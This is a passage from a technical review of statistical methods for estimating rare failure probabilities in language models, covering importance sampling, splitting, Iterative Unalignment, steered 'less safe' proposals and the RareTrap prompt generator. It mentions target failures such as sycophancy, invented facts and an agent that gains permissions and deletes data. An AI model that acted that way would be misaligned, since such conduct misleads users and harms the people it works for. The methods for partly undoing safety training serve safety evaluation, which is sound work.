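Their main theorem applies this to large-deviations problems with finitely many dominating points. If one point has the lowest rate function value, and is therefore more likely than all the others, tilting towards that point alone is strongly probabilistically efficient. If several points tie for the lowest value, the proposal must include them all but can leave out the rest. This is because p₂/p and q₂ both shrink exponentially as the event becomes rarer, while n grows more slowly.

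This could save much searching. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues added random noise to the 784 pixels of an image and estimated how often a small network that recognises handwritten digits changed its answer. A week of computing found 100 dominating points without completing the search. Yet proposals built from between one and 41 of these points gave nearly the same estimates, which also agreed with direct sampling where that was feasible. However, at a noise level where p is 1.17 in 100,000, the nominal 95% interval from a single point contained p in only 88% of tests, compared with 95% for the interval from all 100.

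The experiment gives little evidence about ways of failing that are far from the first dominating point, because the other points were close to the first and therefore largely redundant. At that noise level, about 22% of p lies on the near side of the flat boundary through the first point, where the usual theory gives no control over the weights. But the proposal had not missed that part of the failure set, since about 90 of every 10,000 draws landed there.

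Another of their experiments does have a distant region. A ten-step random walk fails if it strays too far from its starting point in either direction, and both directions are equally likely. A proposal tilted only upwards estimated p at 9.4 in 100 million, with a 95% interval from 8.8 to 10.1, which is about half the true value of 19 in 100 million. Relative to the estimate, this interval was narrower than the one from a proposal that covered both directions.

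This estimator is weakly probabilistically efficient, which Bai and colleagues describe as getting the magnitude right. The definition is weaker than that description, because a discrepancy of 0.999 satisfies it. That discrepancy allows an estimate 1,000 times lower than p but rules out one twice as high as p, even though underestimating is the worse error for a safety claim.

Strong probabilistic efficiency rules this out in the limit, but the limit may be a poor approximation until the failure probability p is extremely small. In an example from the same paper, failures lie above 4 or below −4.04 and the proposal is centred at 4. A test with 1,000 draws almost certainly misses the lower region and gives an estimate 46% too low. If both thresholds grow in proportion, the lower region eventually becomes negligible, consistent with the theorem, but it remains at least a tenth as likely as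 the upper one until p has fallen to about 1 in 10⁵¹.

### When the proposal is learned

With an adaptive method, the variance of the final estimator also depends on luck in the trial run. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, give an example in which p is just under 1%. The trial run has 1,000 draws, so the method has only about ten failures to learn from. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The variance of the resulting estimator ranged from 0.000053 to 0.00045, so the unluckiest proposal needed about 8.5 times as many draws as the luckiest for the same precision. (The paper gives a ratio of 12, which doesn't match its own two variances.)

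They therefore attach a probability to bounded relative error, to allow for bad luck in training. In the weak version, for any confidence level below 100% there is a constant K such that, at each level of rarity, training produces an estimator with relative error of at most K with at least that confidence. In the strong version, the limit has to hold at every level of rarity at once with that confidence. Both versions still rest on variance, so the objection of Bai and colleagues still applies. Neither version counts the resources used in training, which may have to grow as the event becomes rarer.

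### How many draws an imperfect proposal needs

Choi and Glynn replace variance with relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The relative entropy D is the average of ln(F(x)/Q(x)) over failures x drawn from F, where F is the distribution of failures in their natural proportions and Q is the proposal. Estimating the failure probability p accurately takes roughly e^D draws from Q. For direct sampling, D equals ln(1/p), so it takes roughly 1/p draws.

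In the two-tail example, relative entropy separates a minor omission from a serious one, while variance condemns both:

| Centre of the proposal | Share of p missed | Ratio m | Draws needed, e^D |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 10% | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | About 120 |
| 4.5 | 90% | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | About 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |

A region with 10% of the failures contributes 10% of the average in D, and the logarithm reduces the effect of its enormous weights. The rule is reliable only for the exponent. The proposal at 4.5 would need about 10¹⁷ draws to produce one failure below −4.

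Choi and Glynn show that, with fewer draws than the rule requires, the estimator in effect measures a smaller event: the failures that a sample of that size can reach. The estimate is then too low and rises towards p as the sample grows.

They measure this progress with logarithmic relative accuracy. For a sample of e^(rn) draws, where n is now the rarity parameter, it is the limit of

−(1/n) ln |p̂/p − 1|

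as n grows. It equals r/2 for every r exactly when the estimator is logarithmically efficient, which corresponds to the usual rule that four times as many draws halve the error. An estimator that neglects a minor region follows the same rule at first and then stalls. The proposal at −4 stalls after about 500 draws, with an error of about 10%, and makes no further progress until about 10¹⁷. Direct sampling takes 3 million draws to reach the same accuracy but continues to improve. Which of the two is better therefore depends on the tester's budget and the accuracy required.

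D is an average over all failures, so a tester can't calculate it for a real system from the proposal's draws alone if those draws miss a region that contains failures.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Yang and colleagues score their estimators by quantile log error, which is the 95th percentile, over repeated runs, of

|log₁₀(p̂/p)|

A quantile log error of 1 means that 95% of runs give an estimate within a factor of ten of p, and 0.3 means within a factor of two. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. With only 128 draws after training, their method had an average quantile log error of 1.17, a factor of about 15, on 60 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million.

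Yang and colleagues prefer quantile log error to relative mean squared error, the average of (p̂/p − 1)², partly because rare, extreme overestimates make that average hard to measure. Relative mean squared error also penalizes underestimates too lightly for safety work. A program that always prints 0 without running the model has a relative mean squared error of 1. An estimator that returns exactly p in 98% of runs and 11 times p in the rest does worse, with an error of 2. The estimator's quantile log error is 0, a perfect score, while the program's is infinite.

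Because the worst 5% of runs don't count, an estimator that returned p in 96% of runs and a thousandth of p in the other 4% would also score 0. A developer who ran it 20 times and published the lowest result would have a 56% chance of publishing one of the low estimates.

The percentile is also less reliable when it is estimated from fewer repetitions. Yang and colleagues evaluate each trained proposal with 64,000 draws, enough for 500 separate estimates of 128 draws each but only 15 of 4,096. The 95th percentile of 15 values is hardly distinguishable from their maximum.

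### Scoring by the cost of mistakes

Quantile log error treats an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high as equally bad. A developer deciding whether to release a model may consider the low one much more costly. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score with an adjustable penalty for underestimates, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

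B(p, p̂) = ∫ (t − p)(t + s)^(−α) dt, taken from t = p to t = p̂

The integral adds up the distance from the truth at every probability t between p and p̂. The factor (t + s)^(−α) gives more weight to values of t near zero, so raising α penalizes underestimates more heavily. The small positive shift s keeps this factor finite at t = 0, so an estimate of zero has a large but finite loss, whereas a score based on log(p̂) would make the loss infinite. To compare events of different rarity, the tester multiplies each loss by p^(α−2) before averaging. An optional factor, p^(−γ), gives the rarest events extra weight.

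With s and γ at zero, errors of a factor of ten have these losses at any p:

| α | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (squared error) | 0.41 | 40.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 2 (Itakura–Saito loss) | 6.70 | 1.40 |
| 2.5 | 16.1 | 0.72 |

Halving the shift s would double the loss for an estimate of zero. With α at 2 and the value of s that Parulekar and Liu use for that setting, this loss is about 3,000 when p is one in a billion and about 3 million when p is one in a million, so a single zero can decide a comparison between two estimators.

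Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare estimators of how often a random input makes a small language model rank a given token first. Their own method, a form of splitting, gives estimates scattered around the true values. A rival method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. With α at 1.5, splitting has the lower loss on two of the three models tested and ties on the third. With α at 2, the ranking reverses and the rival has the lower loss. The same reversal appears under two older measures, squared error in the logarithm and Itakura–Saito loss. (The reference probabilities come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so a token with a p of one in a billion appeared only about four times, which is a relative error of nearly 50%.)

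The ranking can reverse because the best report depends on α. Suppose an evaluator believes that p is equally likely to be ten times some central value or one tenth of it. At α = 1.5, reporting the central value minimises the expected loss. At α = 2, the best report is about five times the central value, and at α = 2.5 it is about nine times. The best report at α = 2 is also the expected value of p, which is the right figure for predicting the number of failures. An estimator that tends to overestimate on a logarithmic scale can therefore be more useful than one that is centred on that scale. But a developer who chooses α after seeing the results can also choose which estimator ranks first, so the evaluator should fix α in advance.

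### What these criteria add to a safety claim

The case against variance holds only if the missed region is minor, and the draws don't show whether it is. The proposals at −4 and 4.5 look equally reliable from their draws. The theorem of Bai and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring a tilt towards the most likely failure. For a small network, an optimiser can prove which failure is most likely. Someone testing a language model usually starts from known failures, which may be the easiest to find rather than the most likely to occur.

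Direct sampling could check how much undiscovered ways of failing add to p. But showing with 95% confidence that they add at most one in a million takes 3 million draws without such a failure, and importance sampling was meant to avoid a test of that size. Bai and colleagues acknowledge the risk of underestimation and call for diagnostics that would detect it. They offer their criterion as a complement to the variance-based ones, for problems where finding every dominating point is infeasible.

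These criteria help little in setting an upper bound on p. An importance-sampling estimate p̂ is never negative and its average is p, so by Markov's inequality it can reach 20 times p in at most 5% of tests. A tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is greater than p̂/20, whatever the variance. No similar rule limits how far p̂ can fall below p, so it is much harder to show that a failure is rare than to show that it is not extremely rare.

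A quantile can provide an upper bound indirectly. If an estimator is at most ten times too low in 95% of runs on events with known probabilities, ten times its estimate is a 95% upper bound for a new failure, provided the estimator behaves the same way on that failure. A loss with α above 1.5 helps a tester choose an estimator that errs on the high side, but it doesn't limit the error.

The criteria are most useful for estimates, because an estimate of a tiny probability often needs only the right order of magnitude. A claim of "about one in a million", with a quantile log error of 1, means between 250 and 25,000 failures a day at ChatGPT's 2025 volume. That range could be enough to decide whether a failure needs urgent work, but not how many people should review the reports.

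Comparing two failure rates requires more accurate estimates than reporting one. If each estimate is within a factor of ten of the true value, their ratio can be off by a factor of 100, so an apparent tenfold improvement could be a tenfold deterioration. Ruling out a deterioration in this case would require both estimates to be within a factor of about three.

A missed region can also matter more for a new model than for the old one. Suppose the old model fails in a known way nine times in a million uses and in an undiscovered way once in a million. Retraining cuts the known failures to 0.09 in a million and leaves the undiscovered ones unchanged. The developer measures a hundredfold improvement, but the total rate has fallen only about ninefold, from 10 to 1.09 in a million. The undiscovered failures' share of the total has risen from 10%, which is too small to matter much under any of these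 criteria, to 92%.

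## Estimators built for language models

Nobody has a list of dominating points for a language model, so a tester has to find a proposal by search or training, or use a method that doesn't need one. Most published methods are forms of importance sampling, and two properties of the proposal determine their accuracy.

### Where the variance comes from

Yang and colleagues split the variance of an importance-sampling estimate into a part for each property. Let r be the chance that one draw from the proposal is a failure. Let F be the distribution of failures in their natural proportions, as the original model produces them, and let G be the distribution of the failures that the proposal produces. With N draws, the variance is

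Var(p̂) = (p²/N) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

where χ² is the average of (F(x)/G(x) − 1)² over failures x drawn from G. The term (1 − r)/r is the cost of draws that turn out not to be failures. The term χ²/r is the cost of uneven weights. It vanishes when the proposal makes every failure more common by the same factor, and it grows when the proposal favours some failures and neglects others.

For the ratio m, the second moment divided by p², this gives

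m = (1 + χ²)/r

For the dice loaded towards six, r is 0.35. Ten sixes can come up in only one way, so χ² is zero and m is 2.9. For the bell curve shifted to 4.75, r is 0.5 and χ² is 2.2, which gives the m of 6.4 found earlier. In direct sampling, r equals p and χ² is zero, so m is 1/p.

Making failures more common reduces the number of draws needed, but only up to a point. If the weights are even, a proposal that fails in 10% of draws needs 900 draws for a relative error of 10%, and one that fails in half of them needs 100. Uneven weights can increase the number of draws needed without limit. The proposal centred at 4.5 in the two-tail example also fails in half its draws, but its χ² is more than 10¹⁷.

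A tester can find r by counting failures. To estimate χ², the tester has only the weights of the failures that turned up. The usual summary of those weights is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is the number of equally weighted draws that the unequally weighted ones are worth. Divided by the number of failures, it approaches 1/(1 + χ²) as the sample grows. For the proposal at 4.5, a test of 10,000 draws would show an effective sample size of about 32% of the failures, which looks healthy. The true share is less than 1 in 10¹⁷, because the test contains no failures from the lower tail.

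### Why long outputs are harder

The importance weight of a whole response is a product with one factor for each token:

w(x) = ∏ P(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) / Q(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

Small disagreements between the proposal and the original model therefore build up. Suppose the factors are independent and the logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the two models typically differ by about 10% on each token. The uneven weights then multiply the number of draws needed by about e^(0.01L) for a response of L tokens. This multiplier is 1.1 for 10 tokens, 2.7 for 100, and about 22,000 for 1,000 tokens, which is less than two pages of text.

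A tester can limit the growth by keeping the proposal close to the original model at every token or by changing only part of the response. The main importance samplers for language models do one or both.

### Searching for inputs

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2025) set the first widely used benchmark for this problem in *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models*. The model always picks the most likely next token, so only the input, a sequence of independently drawn tokens, is random. A "failure" occurs when the model picks one specified token. Wu and Hilton supplied the reference probabilities that Parulekar and Liu later used, covering models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions.

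Two of the methods are importance samplers that look for inputs on which the chosen token scores highly. One uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the score, then samples the helpful tokens more often. The other starts from an input and changes it step by step, accepting changes more readily if the score goes up. In the long run, it samples from an exponentially tilted input distribution, drawing each input x with probability proportional to P(x)·e^(score(x)/T), where T controls the strength of the search.

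Both methods need access to the model's internals, and they need the probability of each input under the reference distribution. That probability is easy to calculate when the tokens are drawn independently, but not for real users' messages.

Their activation-based alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, avoids the search. It runs the model on n random inputs and records the internal activations just before the output layer. It rescales these so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, then splits each one into a component that raises the score of the chosen token and a remainder. Pairing every component with every remainder turns n real activations into n² artificial ones. From 65,536 inputs it would get 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the reference runs used. The pairing is valid only if the components and remainders are independent, which the rescaling doesn't guarantee because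 uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than the activation-based method, which did better than direct sampling. Parulekar and Liu got different results when they ran the same methods on 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The input searches often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so their estimates were zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate the probabilities.

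The scoring probably explains part of the difference. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, which turned the zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting that curve requires the true probabilities of similar events, which a developer measuring a real failure would not have.

*Measuring nines of reliability* (Eungyeup Kim, Chenchen Gu and colleagues, 2026) also treats the input as random. It studies school-mathematics benchmarks that models have nearly saturated. "Five nines" of reliability means a success rate of 99.999%, or a failure probability of one in 100,000. A fixed benchmark can't support such a claim. GSM8K, the best known of these benchmarks, has 1,319 test questions, so even a perfect score gives a 95% upper bound on the failure probability of about 2 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in 100,000 by direct sampling would take 300,000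 correct answers in a row, so an estimator needs a way to generate new problems and a way to use fewer of them.

### A steered model as the proposal

In Angell and colleagues' method, the tester fixes a request and treats the response as random. The proposal distribution is the same model with its safety training partly undone, which they build in three steps.

The first step is to build a steering vector that makes the model less safe. This vector is the difference between the model's average activations at one layer on a set of unsafe examples and on a set of safe ones. The method therefore requires examples of the failure, or of something close to it.

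The next step brings the unsafe model closer to the original by mixing the two at every token, with a share α for the original. The unsafe model can also write only the opening of the answer and leave the original to finish it. After the switch, every factor in the weight is 1, so the rest of the answer doesn't make the weights more uneven, however long it is. This suits requests where the model's first few words determine whether it will comply, but it is less suited to failures that develop late.

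Finally, they choose the steering strength, the share α and the switching point. They draw answers from proposals with randomly chosen settings, reweight the harmful ones to their natural proportions, and pick the setting that gives those answers the highest average log-probability. As the number of answers grows, this choice approaches the setting with the smallest relative entropy D, which roughly determines how many draws an imperfect proposal needs. They tune these settings on 10% of the requests, then use the same proposal for all 313.

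Mixing at every token ensures that no failure has a proposal probability of zero, but it limits the weights only loosely. If α is 0.5, each factor in the weight is at most 2, so the weight of a 100-token answer can still reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A tester could get a much stronger guarantee by mixing whole answers, tossing a coin before each one to choose which model writes all of it. The probability of any answer under this mixture is at least half its original probability, so no weight can exceed 2, and m can't exceed 2/p. In the worst case the test would need about twice as many draws as direct sampling, while the proposal at 4.5 needed 12 trillion times as many.

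Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from 10,000 direct draws with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate the probability of a harmful answer when it is around one in 10,000. Matching direct sampling is a modest standard at that probability, because 10,000 direct draws contain one such answer on average, which gives a relative error of about 100%. If 500 steered draws are only as accurate, their estimate has the same error. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, with about 5% of the samples.

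The tester needs the model's activations and token probabilities, so outsiders can apply the method to open models but not to models they can reach only through a chat window.

### Iterative Unalignment

Examples of a one-in-a-billion failure are hard to collect by ordinary sampling. Iterative Unalignment, a method from Yang and colleagues, trains a proposal distribution without such examples. It also fixes the prompt and treats the response as random.

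The tester keeps the exact definition of the failure for the final count and writes a separate "surrogate" to guide the training. The surrogate is a smooth score that the model's own token probabilities supply even when no failure occurs. If the event is that a given word appears, the surrogate is the average log-probability of that word at every position. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Draw 128 responses from the current proposal, which starts as a copy of the original model.
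2. Score each response by its surrogate, minus λ times a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty adds up the relative entropy between the two models' next-token distributions at every position.
3. Adjust the proposal's weights to raise the average score.
4. Calculate the effective sample size. If it is below a target, raise λ so that the proposal stays closer to the original; if it is above, lower λ.

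After 300 rounds, or 38,400 responses, the tester freezes the proposal, draws a fresh sample and calculates the ordinary importance-sampling estimate. The two parts of the training score correspond to the two terms in the variance, with the surrogate raising r and the penalty meant to hold down χ². The proposal settles on a few easy ways of failing if λ is too small, and hardly fails if λ is too large.

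The surrogate can be imprecise. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding the delete command alone. Some draws will then be attempts without the permissions, which waste computation but don't bias the estimate. A surrogate that ignores one way of deleting data is much more dangerous, because training will make that way relatively rarer under the proposal. Neither the penalty nor the effective sample size can detect failures that are missing from the draws.

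#### How well it works

Most of the tests measure how often a given word appears in a short continuation. GPT-2 Small, the main test model, has about 120 million parameters, and Google's Gemma-2 has about 2.6 billion. The reference probabilities are very accurate for events this rare, with relative errors of 0.74% for the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2 and 1.32% for the rarest ten-token event on Gemma-2.

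The trained proposal needed fewer draws than direct sampling in 230 of 235 such cases. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, it needed about 350 draws for ten-token responses and 1,100 for 50-token ones to get within a factor of ten in 95% of repetitions. Direct sampling needed about 90 million for either length. With training included, the average reduction in computation was more than 800-fold at every accuracy tested. Across the 80 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the median reduction was 5,670-fold at the factor-of-ten standard.

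These gains measure efficiency, and the estimates can still be rough. With 128 draws, the 95th-percentile error is 1.2 orders of magnitude, so a developer who estimated a rate of one in 100 million would have to allow for a true rate of one in seven million.

Estimation was harder for Gemma-2, which needed about 1,450 draws at ten tokens where GPT-2 needed 350, perhaps because its vocabulary has 256,000 tokens and GPT-2's has about 50,000. Yang and colleagues also tried less flexible proposals, which shift the activations or the output scores by a fixed amount and leave the weights unchanged. Those did worse, and the classical cross-entropy method gave no measurable gain on 50-token responses.

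One set of tests, closer to a safety problem than the others, uses a simple classifier that adds up a score for each word and flags the response as profane if the total is high enough. For the strictest threshold on ten-token responses from GPT-2, the trained proposal needed 64 draws, while direct sampling needed about 35,000. A surrogate was easy to write because the classifier is a sum over words. Writing one would be much harder for a judge that evaluates meaning. The longest response tested also had only 50 tokens, while an agent's transcript can have thousands.

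### Splitting over levels

Splitting needs no importance weights over the tilted distribution, so some versions work on models whose token probabilities are secret. The tester chooses a score and a series of rising thresholds, and writes p as a product:

p = P(above L₁) · P(above L₂ | above L₁) · … · P(failure | above L_K₋₁)

At each level, the tester discards the runs below the threshold, copies the survivors, and alters the copies at random while keeping them above the threshold. The share of runs that survive each level estimates one factor of the product.

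If each factor is 0.1, estimating a probability of one in a million takes six levels. With 1,000 independent runs at each level, the squared relative error is about 6 × 9/1,000, so the relative error is about 23%. Direct sampling with the same 6,000 runs would have a relative error of about 1,300%. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes nine levels, and keeping the error at 23% takes 1,500 runs per level, so total work grows by a factor of only 2.25. In this ideal form, splitting is logarithmically efficient.

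In practice, the copies resemble their parents. If failures fall into separate groups and one group has no survivors from the early levels, small alterations may never reach it, so the method can miss those failures, as a bad proposal can.

#### Splitting in activation space

Making a small change to a copy is difficult with text, because changing one token can completely change the model's output. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply splitting to activations, using Wu and Hilton's benchmark. They record the final activations for a sample of random inputs, rescale them, and fit a Student-t distribution (a heavy-tailed bell curve) to each coordinate. The score is the chosen token's margin over its strongest competitor, and this margin has to reach zero. At each level, the sampler moves the copied activations in small steps that follow the fitted distribution, and rejects any step that takes the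 score below the threshold.

The tester needs to read activations and run the output layer, but doesn't need gradients through the whole model or the probability of each input. However, ideal splitting is unbiased for the distribution it samples from, which here is the fitted curve. If the curve's tail is too thin, the estimate will be too low however long the sampler runs. Parulekar and Liu attribute their worst underestimates, most of them on inputs made of hexadecimal characters, to this kind of mismatch. The sampler can also reach activations that no text would produce.

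In tuning experiments, the median loss was about five times higher with a normal curve than with a Student-t. All the evidence comes from models with at most four layers, although the reference values go as low as one in a billion.

#### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, which is built for models that a tester can only send prompts to and read answers from. RareTrap solves the problem of altering text by constructing its own reference distribution. The tester draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve. A fixed formula turns these into 40 points in the space where a small open model represents its tokens, and each point becomes the nearest token. A small change to the 200 numbers makes a small change to the prompt, so ordinary splitting works.

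The failures are runaway answers, for example those at least 20,000 tokens long, and answers that repeat themselves endlessly. Both have a natural score. The method starts with up to 1,000 prompts and keeps the worst tenth at each level, which requires 900 new answers per level. With 3,700 answers in total, it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 runs past 20,000 tokens on 0.034% of these prompts. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 1.3%, and in nearly every case the model had used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

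Eshra and colleagues do not report how much more efficient RareTrap is than direct sampling. If the copies at each level were independent, the Claude estimate would have a relative error of about 17%, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 answers to match it. That would be a 28-fold saving, but the real saving is smaller because the copies are related. The "200 evaluations" in the paper's summary refer to cases in which at least a tenth of prompts cause the failure. In those cases, the program stops and reports the result of direct sampling.

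These probabilities describe strings of 40 tokens that no user is likely to type. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of these strings. Replacing the small model that defines the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of more than 50, because it changed the reference distribution. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge this and present the figures as a common yardstick for comparing models. They compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five RareTrap runs fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling. They do not claim that RareTrap is accurate for probabilities smaller than the ones in those four cases.

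### Splitting partial responses

A model writes its response token by token, so a tester can also split the response partway through. The tester doesn't need to alter the copies of the opening, because they will diverge as the model continues them.

#### Weighted Ensemble

Liu and colleagues do this with a method from the simulation of proteins, Weighted Ensemble. The prompt is fixed and the response is random. The algorithm keeps N partial responses, called walkers, which start with a weight of 1/N each. It then repeats the following steps until the responses are complete:

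1. The original model extends every walker by a few tokens.
2. The algorithm sorts the walkers into bins of responses that seem about equally likely to end in failure.
3. Each occupied bin gets a similar number of walkers for the next round. The algorithm picks them at random from the bin's current members, in proportion to weight and with repeats allowed, and divides the bin's total weight equally among them.

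The estimate is the total weight of the walkers that end in failure. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 walkers look harmless and ten look suspicious. After step 3 there are about 500 of each, so half the computation goes to a group that represents 1% of the probability. Each harmless walker now has a weight of 0.00198, and each suspicious one has a weight of 0.00002.

The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins, though a bad choice can increase its variance. If a bin has n places and total weight W, a walker with weight w in that bin gets n·w/W copies on average, each with weight W/n. The copies therefore have a total weight of w on average, the same as the original walker.

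They can increase it considerably. In a test with toxic children's stories, where p is about 1.2 in 100,000, the best version was 2.2 times as efficient as direct sampling. It sorted early openings by the model's internal activations and later ones by their toxicity so far. Sorting by toxicity throughout was worse than direct sampling, at 0.38 times its efficiency, because the first sentences of a story that will turn toxic usually look innocent. Random bins managed 0.18. (The same calculation puts the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues at about 0.6 on this prompt, though spreads measured over 40 runs are rough.)

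The version that sorts by the score alone needs no access to the model's internals, but it does need a service that will continue a partial response, which an ordinary chat product may not offer. Liu and colleagues also prove that the estimate becomes approximately normal as the number of walkers grows, and they derive its variance. That result holds p fixed, so it does not establish how many walkers are needed for a rarer failure.

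#### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

The ideal score for a partial response is h(x₁…xₜ), its chance of ending in failure, but h takes too much computation to calculate. *Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* uses a learned approximation to h, called a twist. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) adapted the technique to language models. The sampler extends many partial responses at once, gives each a weight that depends on how much its twist has risen, and copies them in proportion to weight. The estimate of p is the product of the average weights from all the rounds, with a final correction that replaces the last twist with the judge's verdict. With a perfect twist, the estimate would have no variance.

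A poor twist makes the estimator less efficient, but any positive twist leaves it unbiased, as *Foresight* (2026) notes in applying the technique to random processes that a simulator can reverse. The paper also notes that a classifier trained to recognise the approach of failure can estimate p directly, but the estimate has no error bar and is biased if the classifier is miscalibrated. Using the same classifier as a twist avoids both problems, because the sampler still has to reach real failures. This also applies to safety testing.

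Training the twist is the difficult part because it requires examples of failure. *Foresight* gets its examples by starting inside the rare event, simulating forwards, and reversing the paths. A language model writes in only one direction, so a tester can't easily do the same. A tester can instead begin with an easy threshold and raise it in stages. In August 2026, four of the five researchers who developed Weighted Ensemble published *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, which combines twists with levels.

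### Sampling whole paths

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), by Jake Dorman and colleagues, adapts an approach from physics, where researchers study rare reactions by sampling entire trajectories. For a fixed prompt, the method defines a series of tilted distributions over complete responses, each favouring high scores more strongly than the last. It samples from them by repeatedly rewriting part of an existing response and accepting or rejecting the result according to the change in score. It then combines samples from these distributions to estimate probabilities under the original model.

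The tests use TinyStories, a small story-writing model, and measure how often its stories have an unusual readability score. The method can estimate the whole distribution of a score in one study, while most of the others estimate the probability of one event at a time. The reference values come from direct sampling, so they don't reach the far tail.

Yang and colleagues tried path sampling on their one-word events, using 1.38 times the total compute of one of their own estimates. It was accurate for moderately rare words but found no examples of words rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute the misses to the sampler's reliance on small local changes, which make isolated groups of failures hard to find even when the score that guides the search is informative. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and they tested it on only one kind of event.

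### What the methods guarantee

None of the methods in the table below has a proof of bounded relative error or logarithmic efficiency for a language model. For an importance sampler, such a proof would need an upper bound on (1 + χ²)/r that stays constant or grows slowly as the failure becomes rarer. Establishing that bound requires knowing where all the failures are. Ideal splitting, which uses independent copies at every level, is logarithmically efficient, but no one can show that the copies are independent in any splitting method for language models.

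Several of these estimators are unbiased, but that is a weak guarantee for a rare event. Weighted Ensemble with random bins is unbiased, yet it returned zero in 91% of runs in the toxic-story test. The rest of the evidence is measured gains, which apply only to the events tested. These gains also use different standards, so they can't be used to rank the estimators. A 20-fold gain at a probability near one in 10,000 and an 800-fold gain near one in 100 million could come from equally good proposals, because direct sampling performs much worse on the rarer event.

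| Method | What is random | Access needed | Rarest probability checked | Gain over direct sampling | What is proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input search | Input | Gradients or scores, and input probabilities | One in a billion, often with estimates of zero | Better on average, no single factor | Unbiased in principle |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Input | Activations | One in a billion | Better on average, no single factor | Nothing; tends to overestimate |
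| Steered proposal | Output | Activations, token probabilities, examples of failure | About one in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer draws | Unbiased |
| Iterative Unalignment | Output | Trainable weights and a surrogate | About one in a billion | More than 800 times less computation below one in 10 million | Unbiased |
| Weighted Ensemble | Output | Ability to continue partial responses; activations for the best version | About one in 80,000 | About 2 times at best on that event | Unbiased; normal for many walkers at fixed p |
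| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Output | Token probabilities and a trained twist | About one in 80,000 | None on that event | Unbiased for any positive twist |
| Activation-space splitting | Input | Activations and output layer | One in a billion | No single factor | Unbiased only for the fitted curve, with ideal sampling |
| RareTrap | Artificial prompts, plus the output for commercial models | Prompts and answers only | Four events within reach of direct sampling | No measured factor | No efficiency result for language models |
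| Path sampling | Output | Ability to rewrite responses, and a score | About one in 100,000 | None on rarer one-word events | No efficiency result for language models |

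## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

A tester can estimate the probability of a rare failure without producing it, by measuring more common failures and extending the trend. This takes few samples no matter how rare the failure is, but the estimate depends on how the trend behaves where the tester has no data.

Wu and Hilton included a simple version in their benchmark. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting these scores to probabilities. They measured how far the chosen token's logit fell below the highest one on random inputs, fitted a normal curve to these gaps, and used the curve's tail to estimate how often the gap would be zero.

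The extrapolated probability depends heavily on the choice of curve. Normal and logistic curves are both bell-shaped, and with the same mean and standard deviation they are hard to tell apart in a small test. In 1,000 draws, about 23 from the normal curve and 26 from the logistic lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. Beyond five standard deviations, the probability is 0.29 in a million for the normal curve and 115 in a million for the logistic, about 400 times higher.

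### Error from the assumed curve

Most extrapolations fit a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate and extend it. If the slope is wrong, the error in the estimate grows with the distance extrapolated. For example, a 10% error in the slope over four orders of magnitude puts the estimate off by 0.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 2.5.

| Distance extended | Miss if the slope is 10% off | Miss if it is 30% off |
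|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 4 orders of magnitude | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 6 orders of magnitude | 4 times | 63 times |

A bend in the curve can cause a larger error. Suppose the rate falls from 10% to 1% over the last step that the tester can measure, and the system of interest is five steps further on. A straight line predicts one failure in 10 million. If each step instead lowers the logarithm of the rate by 10% less than the step before, the true rate is about 2 in a million, 21 times higher. More samples would make the slope more precise and could reveal a bend within the measured range, but not one beyond it.

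The efficiency criteria don't measure this error. Bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency describe how much an estimator's results vary, and they assume that the average result is p. An extrapolation can give nearly the same answer every time and still be wrong by a factor of 21. The quantile log error that Yang and colleagues use would reveal the error, but only for an event whose true probability the tester already knows.

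### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues extrapolate across queries. They estimate the failure probability p(c) of each query in a small evaluation set, and forecast the highest p(c) among many more queries from the same distribution. They first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p(c))

and then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

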